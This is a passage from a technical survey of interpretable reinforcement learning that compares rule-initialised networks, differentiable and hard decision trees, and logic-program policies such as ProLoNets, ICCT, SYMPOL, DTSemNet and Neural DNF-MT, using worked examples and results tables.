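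The 15 participants were between 21 and 29 years old and mostly computer science students. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each talked through a strategy and then assembled it on a screen from ready-made actions and tests, such as "Fire 1 is to my west". The software combined each participant's choices into a decision tree, which became a ProLoNet. The study compared these ProLoNets with ones that started from random values, the best of the other methods on this task.

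| | Median reward before training | Median reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rules | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random starting values | −87 | −52 |

Both differences between the rows are statistically significant. The participants' networks performed better before training than the randomly initialized networks did after training. Training then improved on the participants' rules, and the test statistic Silva and Gombolay report implies that at most two of the 15 agents got worse.

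Scores varied widely between participants, which the medians don't show. After training, the middle half of their agents' scores spanned 29 points. Since no agent can score above zero, at least a quarter of the agents scored −29 or lower, which is worse than the median agent before training. Poor rules apparently still limited some agents after training.

The participants knew something about computing, and the researchers had already chosen the tests, so the study doesn't show that just anyone could program such an agent. A test such as "I am the closest drone to Fire 2" solves much of the problem of dividing the work between drones that cannot talk to each other. The study found no effect of previous experience with robots or strategy games on how useful a participant's rules were, but with 15 people it could have detected only a large one.

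### Whether a person can still read the tree

These experiments measure reward but do not test whether the wildfire participants could read their trees after training, predict what the drones would do, or correct a mistake.

Before training, a ProLoNet is about as readable as the tree it came from, since each test has one named input and one threshold. Training can quickly change this. Suppose the gardener's test for a hot hour ends up as

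0.9 × temperature + 0.4 × humidity > 50

At 60% humidity, the test now passes above about 28.9 °C, and at 85% humidity above about 17.8 °C, so the label "hot" no longer fits. If the gardener wants to raise the limit from 28 to 30 °C, she can't just change the number, because the test no longer contains a 28. She can still find the test, since growth replaces only leaves and keeps the original tests. But changing its threshold of 50 would alter the limit at every humidity, and the effect on the vent would also depend on the other tests and on leaves whose weights have changed. In a task with 37 or 193 inputs, each test could become a sum with that many terms.

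Silva and Gombolay do offer evidence that training changes the tests. At intervals during training, they measured the average squared difference between the current and initial weights, thresholds and leaves, and they conclude that finished policies are "not rehashes of the originals". This measures how far the parameters moved, not how much the policy changed. Multiplying a test's weights and threshold by ten moves them a long way but only makes the same condition sharper. Conversely, a small change in one threshold could reverse the action in a state that the agent visits often. Comparing the trained network's actions with the original tree's, state by state, would have shown how much of the person's policy remained.

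The trained soft tree can be converted into a more readable hard tree, in which each test again uses one input and a single leaf determines the action. The hard tree may produce different actions from the soft tree.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The wildfire participants had to build their trees from a menu. Tambwekar and colleagues (2023) instead build the tree from natural language instructions, so people can describe a strategy in their own words. However, translating the instructions into a tree can introduce errors before training begins.

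The strategies that Silva and Gombolay's participants described show what such a translator has to handle. One participant wanted a drone to try a direction and turn round if the distance to the fire did not shrink. This requires remembering the previous distance, which RATLE's state units could do but a tree over the current state cannot. The same person wanted drones to head north-west or north-east, but only the four main directions were available. Another participant summed up part of a strategy as "check if the drone is west of you. If so move east". The participant probably meant the fire, not the drone, and "east" should certainly have been "west", so a literal translation would send the drone the wrong way.

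People would therefore need to check the translated tree, ideally before training, while every test is still short and has a name.

### Rules that stay outside the network

Two methods from 2026 keep the rules outside the network, so the tests in those rules don't change their meaning. Both use logical rules with variables, which a ProLoNet cannot represent. In DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, one such rule is to open any locked door if the agent is carrying a key of the same colour. This one rule covers every combination of doors and keys, but the designer must supply a procedure that translates each state into predicates such as "locked" and "same colour".

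*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) gives two ways of using the rules with PPO. One of them, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the network's probability for each recommended action by 1 + λε, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. λ, which is at most 1, expresses trust in the rules, and ε falls steadily during training. If the network gives the only recommended action a probability of 0.10 and both λ and ε are 1, the agent takes that action with a probability of 0.20/1.10, or about 0.18. The rules therefore make good actions more frequent in the agent's early experience, and this effect falls to zero as training continues.

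H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term to the training objective and doesn't change how the agent chooses actions. It builds a reference policy from the rules, giving each recommended action weight η and every other action weight 1 − η. With η = 0.9 and one recommended action out of five, the reference probabilities are 0.69 for that action and 0.08 for each of the others. The extra term has the same form as PPO's own objective but compares the network with this reference instead of with its previous version. If an action turns out better than expected, the term encourages it only until its probability is 20% above the reference, at PPO's usual setting. That limit is 0.83 for the recommended action but only about 0.09 for each of the others. The main PPO objective can still raise the other actions' probabilities further, so the agent can depart from the rules, but more slowly.

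Murari and colleagues derived the rules in these experiments from an agent's experience in small, easy versions of each task, not from a person, and reused them unchanged in harder versions. On the largest DoorKey grid, with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return. In OfficeWorld, where an agent runs errands between rooms, it again learned fastest at first, but on the two harder tasks its return levelled off and the slower H-PPO-SymLoss finished highest. Steering the agent's actions seems to help it find rewards, while steering the objective has more influence on its final policy.

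*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) applies the same idea to deep Q-learning. The rules make recommended actions more likely than others when the agent explores, and rescale the Q-values when it acts on its estimates. A confidence parameter sets how far to trust the rules, and their influence declines along with exploration. The method leaves the network's update unchanged, so the bonus should not spread to the values of earlier states as it does in RATLE.

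Keeping the rules outside the network has advantages for the person who writes them. The rules stay exactly as written, they can be incomplete, and changing one during training takes effect at the next step. But in the main experiments of Murari and colleagues, the influence of the rules falls to zero, after which an ordinary network makes all the decisions. The rules are still readable, but editing them no longer changes what the agent does, and checking whether the agent still acts as they recommend requires a separate comparison.

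## Differentiable decision trees: what changes when a soft tree is made hard

A trained ProLoNet is still a soft tree, which people cannot follow like a flow chart. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes this to each test mixing several inputs and all the leaves contributing at once. Discretisation, which converts the soft tree into a hard one, removes both obstacles but can change the policy's actions in two ways.

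Suppose the first test in a soft tree gives its "yes" branch a weight of 0.7 and its "no" branch 0.3. The "yes" branch leads to a second test, which gives 0.57 of that weight to a "left" leaf and the rest to a "right" leaf. The "no" branch leads to another "right" leaf. The three leaves have weights of 0.4 (left), 0.3 (right) and 0.3 (right). A hard tree follows the branch with the larger weight at each test, so it chooses left. The soft tree adds the weights of the two "right" leaves and chooses right by 0.6 to 0.4.

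Reducing a test to one input can also reverse its result. Suppose a test has weights [0.9, 0, 0.8, 0] and a threshold of 0.2. In the state [0.3, 0, −0.5, 0], the weighted sum is 0.27 − 0.40 = −0.13, so the test fails. If only the largest weight is kept, the sum is 0.27 and the test passes. The state then goes down the other branch, where the later tests may be different.

### Discretising after training

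Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, convert a trained soft tree in five steps:

1. In each test, find the input with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight.
3. Set the weight to 1 and all the others to 0. The test above becomes "first input greater than 0.22".
4. Replace the logistic function with a plain yes or no.
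5. In each leaf, set the largest action weight to 1 and the others to 0.

Applied to an untrained ProLoNet, these steps should return the tree that the person wrote. However, the paper's formula for step 1 compares signed weights, so it chooses a weight of 0.1 over one of −2. If "colder than 10 °C" entered the network as a weight of −1 on temperature and 0 on everything else, the formula would select one of the zeros, and the threshold would then be divided by zero. Comparing absolute values avoids this, as long as the conversion also reverses the inequality when the chosen weight is negative.

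A more serious problem is that the steps ignore what the discarded inputs contributed. The gardener's trained test for a hot hour was 0.9 × temperature + 0.4 × humidity > 50, which at 60% humidity passes above 28.9 °C. Discretisation removes the 24 points that humidity contributed but doesn't lower the threshold, so the test becomes "temperature above 55.6 °C", which is never true in a working greenhouse. The choice of input also depends on the units. If the network received humidity as a fraction instead of a percentage, the humidity weight would be 40, and the procedure would keep humidity and drop temperature.

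Silva and colleagues trained soft trees and discretised the best ones. They did the same with rule lists, a kind of tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action, as in the gardener's original instructions. The table gives average rewards on cart pole, lunar lander, wildfire tracking and the StarCraft II minigame.

| Policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfires | Minigame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
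| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| The same, made hard | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| The same, made hard | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to the best model's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

On cart pole, the hard tree scores almost as well as the soft one, and on the wildfires it still beats the neural network by a wide margin. On lunar lander, it scores 186 points lower than the soft tree and is not competitive with the best network, although Silva and colleagues describe their hard trees that way. In the minigame, the rule list is the best soft policy but the worse of the two hard ones, so a high reward before conversion is a poor predictor of the reward afterwards.

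These figures measure reward, not fidelity. Two policies can earn the same reward with different actions, and a few changed actions near the ground can crash a lander. If the soft tree flies the craft, a person reading the hard tree is relying on an approximation, as they would be with extracted rules, and has no figure for how often the two trees choose the same action.

When the hard tree is itself the policy, reading it can show weaknesses that the training reward doesn't. The wildfire tree, for example, only moves the drones north or west. This works because the simulated fires always spread from south-east to north-west, but a reader can see immediately that the policy would fail if a fire spread the other way.

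### Why policy gradients suit trees

Silva and colleagues also compared how Q-learning and policy gradients adjust a soft tree's threshold. In their example, an agent moves left or right along four squares and is rewarded for being in either of the middle two. The best policy moves right from squares 1 and 2 and left from squares 3 and 4, so a tree needs only one test, with a threshold of 2.5. The researchers set the leaves to suitable values in advance and calculated which way each method would move the threshold from any starting value.

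Q-learning's update is zero at five thresholds, only one of which is 2.5, so training can stall at a wrong threshold even when the leaves are right. A likely reason is that Q-learning moves the threshold to reduce errors in the estimated returns. Each leaf gives one estimate for several squares, and the threshold with the smallest errors does not necessarily give the best actions. The policy-gradient update is zero only at 2.465 or 2.535, depending on which middle square the agent starts from.

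The example has four states and one adjustable number. It proves that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is in larger trees.

### ICCT: a hard tree at every step

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues keep the tree hard during training instead of converting it afterwards. They call their policies Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). In continuous control, an action is a number, such as a steering angle, rather than a choice from a list.

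Whenever an ICCT chooses an action, each test uses only the input whose weight has the largest absolute value and returns yes or no. The state follows one path to a leaf. A reader of the tree therefore sees the same tests the agent uses.

Hard trees are difficult to train because a small change in a weight usually leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero. ICCT therefore uses hard functions to choose the action and soft ones to compute the gradient, a technique called the straight-through estimator. In the example test, 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07 is positive, so the agent acts on a yes. To compute the gradient, ICCT replaces that yes with σ(0.07) ≈ 0.52, where the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.25. It also replaces the choice of input with a softmax over the absolute weights, which gives the four inputs shares of 0.37, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.15. If the third input would have been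 more useful, training increases its weight, and the test switches to that input once the weight exceeds 0.9.

A leaf can hold a fixed action or a small formula. The user limits how many inputs each formula can use, and training selects which ones. With a limit of two, a leaf might set the steering angle to a weighted sum of the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre, plus a constant.

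Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on four simulated driving tasks: lane keeping, a single-lane ring road, a multi-lane ring road, and a figure-eight track. They also trained soft trees and discretised them afterwards, as Silva and colleagues had done.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 465 | 120.9 | 1,248 | 1,033 |
| The same, made hard afterwards | −43,526 | 68.1 | 665 | 323 |
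| ICCT, fixed actions | 374 | 120.5 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| ICCT, two inputs per leaf | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| ICCT, all inputs per leaf | 477 | 120.7 | 1,249 | 994 |
| Largest neural network | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against converting a tree after training. The soft trees drove about as well as the networks, but their hard versions failed badly. ICCTs with fixed actions, which have the same form as the hard versions, came close to the soft trees on three of the four tasks. This suggests that the hard versions failed because of the conversion rather than because hard trees are too simple for driving.

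Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs outperform neural networks by 33% on the multi-lane ring with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is relative to the average of three networks, one of them very small, but the parameter ratio is relative to the largest. The best of the three networks had 3,266 parameters and scored 1,240, only about 3% below the best ICCT. The comparison still favours ICCTs, whose two-input version has 205 parameters.

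Formulas at the leaves improve the reward but make the tree harder to read. On a continuous version of lunar lander, ICCTs scored 192 with a fixed action at each leaf, and 258, 276 and 301 with formulas that could use two, three and all of the inputs. A reader who reaches a leaf with a fixed action knows what the craft will do, but has to calculate the action if the leaf contains a formula.

### Other ways to train hard trees

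*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses "information loss" to mean the drop in reward that follows discretisation or distillation. Its method, SYMPOL, also trains a hard tree with straight-through gradients, using PPO. Each test stores a score and a separate threshold for every input, and uses the input with the highest score. If training raises humidity's score above temperature's, the test switches to humidity's own threshold. An ICCT test has only one threshold, so after the same switch it would apply a value learned for degrees to a percentage.

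A hard tree is less stable to train than a network, because changing one test near the top can send many states to different leaves. SYMPOL gathers more experience between updates as the agent improves, and averages gradients over larger batches. It also keeps shrinking the scores and the leaf values, so that no input's score gets too far ahead for another input to replace it. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, which doesn't make the policy harder to read because the critic isn't used to choose actions after training.

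Marton and colleagues report trees that average about 50 nodes and perform about as well as neural networks in most of their test environments, and better in those with categorical inputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports that SYMPOL, soft trees and neural networks each had 60 trials to find good settings, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. The design guarantees that no performance is lost at deployment, since the trained tree is the deployed tree. The mismatch instead occurs during training, where the gradient is computed for a slightly different function from the one that chooses actions.

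Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, do without a gradient through the tree. Their method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and repeats four steps up to 1,500 times:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 time steps.
2. For each state visited, use the policy gradient to work out slightly better action probabilities. If opening the vent turned out well, the target might rise from 0.50 to 0.60.
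3. Fit a new tree to these targets, using a standard algorithm for predicting numbers.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, and otherwise go back to the old one.

Every tenth round, DTPO tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and at the end it returns the best copy. This rounding is a small discretisation, but DTPO selects the tree by how well it performs after rounding.

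With at most 16 leaves, DTPO's trees averaged 494 on cart pole, level with a neural network trained by PPO. On a pendulum task with two actions, they scored −628 against the network's −149. VIPER, which copies a trained network into a tree, scored −207 on the same task, so DTPO missed a much better tree of that size. Vos and Verwer describe the two tree methods as competitive overall, and one or the other beat the neural networks in four of the 17 environments.

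DTPO would be awkward for someone who wants to start from written rules. It could use a person's tree as its first policy, but step 3 rebuilds every test from the data, so the new tree might act much like the old one without containing any of its tests. Vos and Verwer mention an earlier method by Likmeta and colleagues in which an expert writes the tests and training adjusts only the leaves. The tests keep their meaning, but training cannot correct a badly chosen threshold.

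*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best tree instead of improving one gradually. It requires a finite list of states and known probabilities for what each action leads to, so it does not apply to an agent that has to learn by trial and error. SPOT alternates between calculating the long-term value of each state under the current tree and finding a tree that chooses better actions given those values. It finds each new tree by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent which input each test uses, which action each leaf outputs and which leaf each state reaches.

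SPOT uses branch and bound to avoid trying every tree. It divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper bound on the reward of the trees in each group. If a group's bound is below the reward of a tree already found, SPOT discards the group. The bound is quick to compute because SPOT picks the best tree in the group separately for each state, which never underestimates the reward of using one tree for all states.

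Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT, an earlier method that puts the whole task into one program. Each had an hour for trees of depth 3 on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, the same on one and worse on three. This head start raised SPOT's score from 0.05 to 0.64 on the task "firewire", but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.65 on a task in which a tiger hunts an antelope. The paper's statement that the version with the head start "consistently outperforms" the others is too strong.

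The tiger's tree also shows how people can misread a simple rule. It covers the grid's 625 states with eight leaves. In open ground, the tiger moves up if its own vertical position is at most 0.4 and down otherwise. This test doesn't use the antelope's position, so a tiger low on the grid moves up even when the antelope is lower. Xiong and colleagues, however, explain the rule as moving up when the tiger is below its prey. Each test in this tree compares one input with a number, so no single test can compare the two animals' positions.

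SPOT could in principle guarantee that every tree it returns obeys a firm rule. Its program already contains constraints that force the policy to be a tree, and someone could add another, such as one requiring the vent to open in warm, damp hours. Xiong and colleagues did not try this.

### Concentrating each test on a few inputs

Work in 2026 has continued on all sides of the problem. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, keeps the tree soft and adds a training penalty for spreading a test's weight over many inputs. The method first converts the absolute weights of a test into shares ρ that sum to 1. For a test with d inputs, the concentration is then

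C = (Σρ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

C is 0 if all inputs have equal shares and 1 if one input has the entire share. The penalty is 1 minus the average C over all the tests. The effective number of inputs is 1/Σρ². The earlier test with weights [0.9, 0, 0.8, 0] has shares of 0.53 and 0.47, so C is 0.34 and the effective number is 1.99.

| Task | Effective inputs, no penalty | Effective inputs, with penalty | Result, no penalty | Result, with penalty |
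|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 inputs) | 8.94 | 1.54 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Digits (64 inputs) | 45.28 | 9.06 | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Cart pole (4 inputs) | 2.94 | 1.62 | 100% | 100% |
| MiniPacman (14 inputs) | 9.46 | 1.96 | 100% | 100% |

The results for Wine and Digits, two classification tasks, are accuracies averaged over five runs. The results for the two games are success rates from one representative run out of two, so there is little evidence on policies. In Digits, concentration varies widely between tests. If every test had the average concentration of 0.66, the effective number of inputs would be about 1.5, but the actual average is 9.06, so some tests still use many pixels.

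The penalty addresses only one of the two obstacles to reading a soft tree. Every leaf still contributes to the output, and inputs with small shares still affect the tests, so reading each test by its main input gives only an approximation. Yang correctly notes that the inspected model is the one that makes the decisions, but leaves measuring the fidelity of single-input rules to future work. Concentrated tests should lose less when discretised, though the threshold problem from the greenhouse example would remain wherever a minor input has large values.

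### Trees that output ten actions

A tree explains one action at a time, while people usually want to know what an agent is about to do over the next few seconds. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) therefore train ICCTs whose leaves output ten actions, one for the current time step and one for each of the next nine.

They try two ways of using the ten actions. In "temporal ensemble", the agent consults the tree at every step and averages the actions its last ten plans gave for that step, weighting newer plans more heavily. At the paper's setting, the newest plan gets about 26% of the weight and the oldest 2%, so the agent remains partly committed to its earlier plans. In "temporal prediction", the agent carries out only the first action of each plan. Training makes the other nine match what the agent goes on to do, so they give the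 user a forecast.

The hardest of their four tasks is a lunar lander with wind, turbulence and random errors in the controls:

| Policy | One action | Ten actions, ensemble | Ten actions, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distilled from a network | 125 | 129 | 176 |
| ICCT trained from scratch | 248 | 161 | 229 |
| ICCT started from the distilled tree | 259 | 258 | 246 |
| Small neural network | 272 | 270 | 273 |

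The third row is a warm start much like a ProLoNet's, except that the starting tree comes from a network and stays hard throughout. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the distilled tree's reward in both the single-action and ensemble versions. Starting from the distilled tree helped most in the ensemble version, where training from scratch went badly. The same procedure should work with a tree written by a person, although the study did not include one. Each result comes from three runs.

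Longer plans make larger trees. On the windy lander, the from-scratch trees grew from about 75 parameters to between 440 and 506. Hirota and colleagues limit this growth by changing the tree's shape during training. When rewards are low and learning has stalled, they split a leaf that the agent uses often but that varies little. They also remove leaves that the agent rarely visits, together with the test above each one. This would be risky for rules written by a person, because a rule for emergencies applies rarely by design, and pruning by visit count could delete it without its author noticing.

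The researchers used the forecasts to predict crashes by feeding the planned actions into a model of the lander. In the 96 test runs with a prediction, the tree's plans gave warning of 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven time steps ahead, and raised 29 false alarms. The overall accuracy of 68% is lower than the 82% from always predicting a safe landing, but a missed crash probably matters more to a human supervisor than a false alarm.

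### Weighted sums without approximation

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) removes the mismatch that straight-through gradients introduce. In its oblique trees, each test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, as in a ProLoNet. Unlike a ProLoNet, these trees are hard, and a neural network called DTSemNet reproduces them exactly.

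Each test reports its margin, the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold or falls short of it. Each leaf then adds up the sizes of all the margins in the tree, leaving out any test on its own path that came out the wrong way for it. In the gardener's original tree at 27 °C and 82% humidity, the margins are −1 for hot, 17 for warm and 2 for damp:

| Leaf | Hot | Warm | Damp | Score | Action |
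|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 17 | 2 | 19 | open |
| not hot, not warm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | shut |
| not hot, warm, damp | 1 | 17 | 2 | 20 | open |
| not hot, warm, not damp | 1 | 17 | 0 | 18 | shut |

The leaf that the hard tree would choose always scores highest, because every test on its path favors it and it keeps every margin, while any other leaf loses at least one. The calculation uses only sums and ReLU units, so ordinary gradients can train it. Each action's score is the highest among its leaves, here 20 for open and 18 for shut. During training, PPO normally turns such scores into probabilities, which would make opening 88% likely in this hour. The policy therefore matches the hard tree exactly only if it always takes the highest-scoring action.

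DTSemNet is less exact for continuous actions, where each leaf has a formula. It first blends the formulas of the four highest-scoring leaves, then gradually reduces the number to one. Panda and colleagues call this free of approximation because, at each stage, the gradient is computed from the function that produces the output. But once only one leaf remains, no gradient reaches the tests, so training adjusts only the formulas. Because the tests were trained on a blend of leaves, a little of the gap between soft and hard trees remains.

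The table gives average rewards over five trained policies. DGT is another method for oblique trees, which uses straight-through gradients.

| Task | DTSemNet | DGT | ICCT | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82.5 | −83.1 | −88.6 | −84 |
| Lunar lander, four actions | 252.5 | 183.6 | −85 | 245 |
| StarCraft II minigame | 15.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 282.5 | 267.9 | 255.6 | 276.1 |
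| Bipedal walker | 325.4 | 244.5 | 301.3 | 315.3 |

DTSemNet beats the neural network in every row. The comparison with DGT is the best test of the training method, since both use weighted sums, and DTSemNet scores 69 points higher on the four-action lander. ICCT scores much lower there, partly because each of its tests may use only one input. On the two continuous tasks, replacing the blend of leaves with straight-through gradients lowered DTSemNet's score by only 2% to 3%.

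The trees that earn this reward are harder to read. The four-action lander's tree has 32 leaves and 31 tests, each with eight weights and a threshold, or 279 numbers in all. Working out one action by hand takes 40 multiplications, compared with five comparisons in a tree of the same depth with one input per test. In the minigame, which has 32 inputs, it takes 192 multiplications. The written tree matches the running policy exactly, and a patient reader could check any single decision, but few people could say what a test with 32 weights measures.

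Because every weight in the tree is also a weight in the network, DTSemNet could encode a person's rules exactly, and the trained network could be converted back into a tree without approximation. Training could still blur the rules, as it does in a ProLoNet.

Some weighted sums are easy to understand. Xiong and colleagues interpreted their tree as checking whether the tiger's height minus the antelope's height is below zero, which is a weighted sum of two inputs. A person can name that quantity, see that the rule is sensible, and change the zero to make the tiger react sooner or later. But the gardener can't tell whether 50 is the right threshold unless she can say what her mixture of temperature and humidity stands for.

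## Neural DNF-MT: a policy translated into a logic program and back

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network structured as a rule set, an "or" of "ands". Unlike KBANN and ProLoNets, the network starts from random weights. After training, an automatic procedure translates it into a logic program, a list of if-then rules that a solver can run. A person can then edit the program and load it back into the network, so human knowledge enters at the end of training rather than the beginning. NLRL and NUDGE, which also learn logical policies, require people to define the possible rules in advance with templates or declarations. Neural DNF-MT needs no such definitions, but its rules have no variables.

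### A unit whose bias depends on its weights

The units come from pix2rule, a system that Cingillioglu and Russo published in 2021. The inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and the output is

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), where β = δ(max|w| − Σ|w|)

Tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1, and any output above 0 counts as true. β is the bias, which is added here rather than subtracted. The formula derives it from the weights, so training does not adjust it separately. The unit acts as an "and" when δ = 1 and as an "or" when δ = −1.

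For example, let warm and damp each have a weight of 6. The largest weight is 6 and the weights sum to 12, so β is −6 for an "and" and 6 for an "or". The last two columns give the total that goes into tanh:

| Conditions that hold | Weighted inputs | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| one | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| neither | −12 | −18 | −6 |

Because the bias is tied to the weights, a condition that weakens during training can drop out of the rule instead of disabling it. In the gardener's original vent unit, the bias stayed at 9 when the weight on damp fell from 6 to 2, so a warm, damp hour no longer opened the vent. In the new "and" unit, the same change moves β from −6 to −2. The total in a warm, dry hour is then 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so the unit is on even without damp.

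Values of δ between −1 and 1 also have a logical meaning. In *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*, Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (2026) use the unit to filter images. They prove that with equal weights it can compute exactly "at least M of N", the kind of rule that MofN extracts. This requires δ = (2M − N − 1)/(N − 1), and δ = 0 gives a majority vote.

Baugh and colleagues start training with δ at 0.1 for "and" units and −0.1 for "or" units, so every unit begins as something close to a weighted majority vote. They then gradually move both values to full strength, because a network that uses strict logic from the start may fail to learn any rules.

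### Choosing exactly one action

The first layer consists of "and" units. The second has one "or" unit for each action, which combines the alternative conditions for taking that action. These two layers allow several actions to be true at once, or none, which was a problem in the original pix2rule network. A 2023 successor solved it by adding a fixed layer that enforces exactly one action, but that network could not represent action probabilities.

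Neural DNF-MT turns the totals of the "or" units into action probabilities with a softmax. (The paper rescales the probabilities to run from −1 to 1 and calls the function "mutex-tanh", hence the "MT".) The agent acts on these probabilities during training. When deterministic rules are extracted, however, each action counts as true if its own total is above 0, regardless of the other totals.

These two readings can disagree. Suppose the totals are 2 for opening the vent and 1 for shutting it. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but both actions count as true. Totals of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same probabilities, and only "open" is true. Training therefore includes a penalty that brings the two readings together:

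penalty = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where q = (tanh(total) + 1)/2

Here p is an action's softmax probability, and the sum runs over the actions. Totals of 2 and 1 give a penalty of 2.68, while totals of 0.5 and −0.5 give 1.16, so training pushes the totals towards the second pair, although the agent behaves identically with either pair.

Three further penalties push values towards discrete levels. One draws the outputs of the "and" units towards −1 or 1, and another does the same for predicates that the network invents. The last is the average of |w|(6 − |w|) over the weights of the "or" units, which is zero for weights of 0, 6 and −6 and highest at 3 and −3. The value 6 is large enough that tanh(6) is within 0.00002 of 1.

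Baugh and colleagues credit several of these penalties with making the policy in their most complex task, Door Corridor, translatable. But in their published settings for that task, two of the three all-or-nothing penalties have a coefficient of 0, and the third, on invented predicates, has a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If those settings are accurate, only the penalty that matches the two readings had any real effect.

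### From the trained network to a program

The translation has four steps:

1. **Prune.** Remove every link whose removal leaves the agent's path through the task unchanged. For a stochastic policy, the test is instead that no action probability moves by more than 0.001. Repeat until no more links can go.
2. **Threshold.** Choose a cut-off. Set weights below it to 0 and all others to 6 or −6, keeping their signs. Replace tanh with a step function that returns −1 or 1.
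3. **Prune again.**
4. **Write the rules.** In each "and" unit, an input with a weight of 6 becomes a condition, and an input with a weight of −6 becomes a condition with "not".

For a deterministic policy, both layers are thresholded with the same cut-off. This produces a program in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language whose answers are stable models like those that C-IL2P networks compute. For a stochastic policy, the "or" layer keeps its trained weights, and the result is a program in ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to conclusions. The ProbLog program needs a separate line of action probabilities for every possible combination of true and false "and" units.

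After thresholding, the match between units and rules is exact. If k of an "and" unit's conditions fail, its total is

6(1 − 2k)

This is 6 when every condition holds and at most −6 otherwise, so the unit is on exactly when the rule applies. Baugh and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies, any thresholded network has an equivalent program and any program of this form has an equivalent network.

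The proof doesn't cover pruning and thresholding, either of which can change the policy, so the program describes the thresholded network exactly but only approximates the trained one. Anyone who wants the deployed policy to match the written rules exactly has to use the thresholded network, even if the trained one earns more reward.

Running the logic program itself would also keep the rules and the policy identical, but it is slower than running the network. In Door Corridor, an ASP solver needed about 0.025 seconds per episode. The network needed 0.004 seconds, or about 0.00001 seconds with eight copies of the task running in parallel.

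### Corridors

The simplest task is a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in square 0 and must reach square 3, but in square 1 the actions "left" and "right" have swapped effects. If the agent knows which square it is in, the extracted program is

```
left   if in square 1
right  if not in square 1
```

This takes the minimum of three steps. In a harder version, the agent senses only the walls beside it, so squares 1 and 2 look the same. An agent that always goes right there bounces between squares 0 and 1, and one that always goes left bounces between 1 and 2. A good policy must therefore be random. One extracted ProbLog program has these probabilities:

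| What the agent senses | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| wall on the left only | 0.041 | 0.959 |
| no walls | 0.581 | 0.419 |

The program is short enough for a reader to calculate the average number of steps it takes, which is 9.3. The best possible policy, which always goes right at the wall and tosses a fair coin elsewhere, takes 9. Across 16 training runs, the networks averaged 9.34 steps before extraction and 9.61 after.

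The longest corridor has 11 squares. The agent starts in square 7 and must reach square 3, and the actions are swapped in squares 5 to 8. Under the program that Baugh and colleagues print, the agent chooses right in squares 5, 6 and 7 and left everywhere else, and again reaches the goal in the minimum number of steps. But the program is wrong in square 8, which the agent never visits on this route. An agent placed there would choose left, move to square 9 because of the swap, choose left again and return to square 8, repeating this loop until time ran out.

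A reader who knows the corridor can find this fault in the program within a minute, although the agent's perfect score does not reveal it. Pruning makes such faults more likely because it preserves behaviour only on the path the agent takes.

### Blackjack and Taxi

In a simplified version of Blackjack, the agent sees its own total, the dealer's visible card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It then takes another card or stops. The table compares policies that sample actions from their probabilities. The last column gives the share of states in which a policy's most probable action differs from that of a reference policy in Sutton and Barto's textbook.

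| Policy | Win rate | Differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.84% | 15.9% |
| Neural DNF-MT before extraction | 42.17% | 20.7% |
| Neural DNF-MT after extraction | 40.79% | 27.9% |

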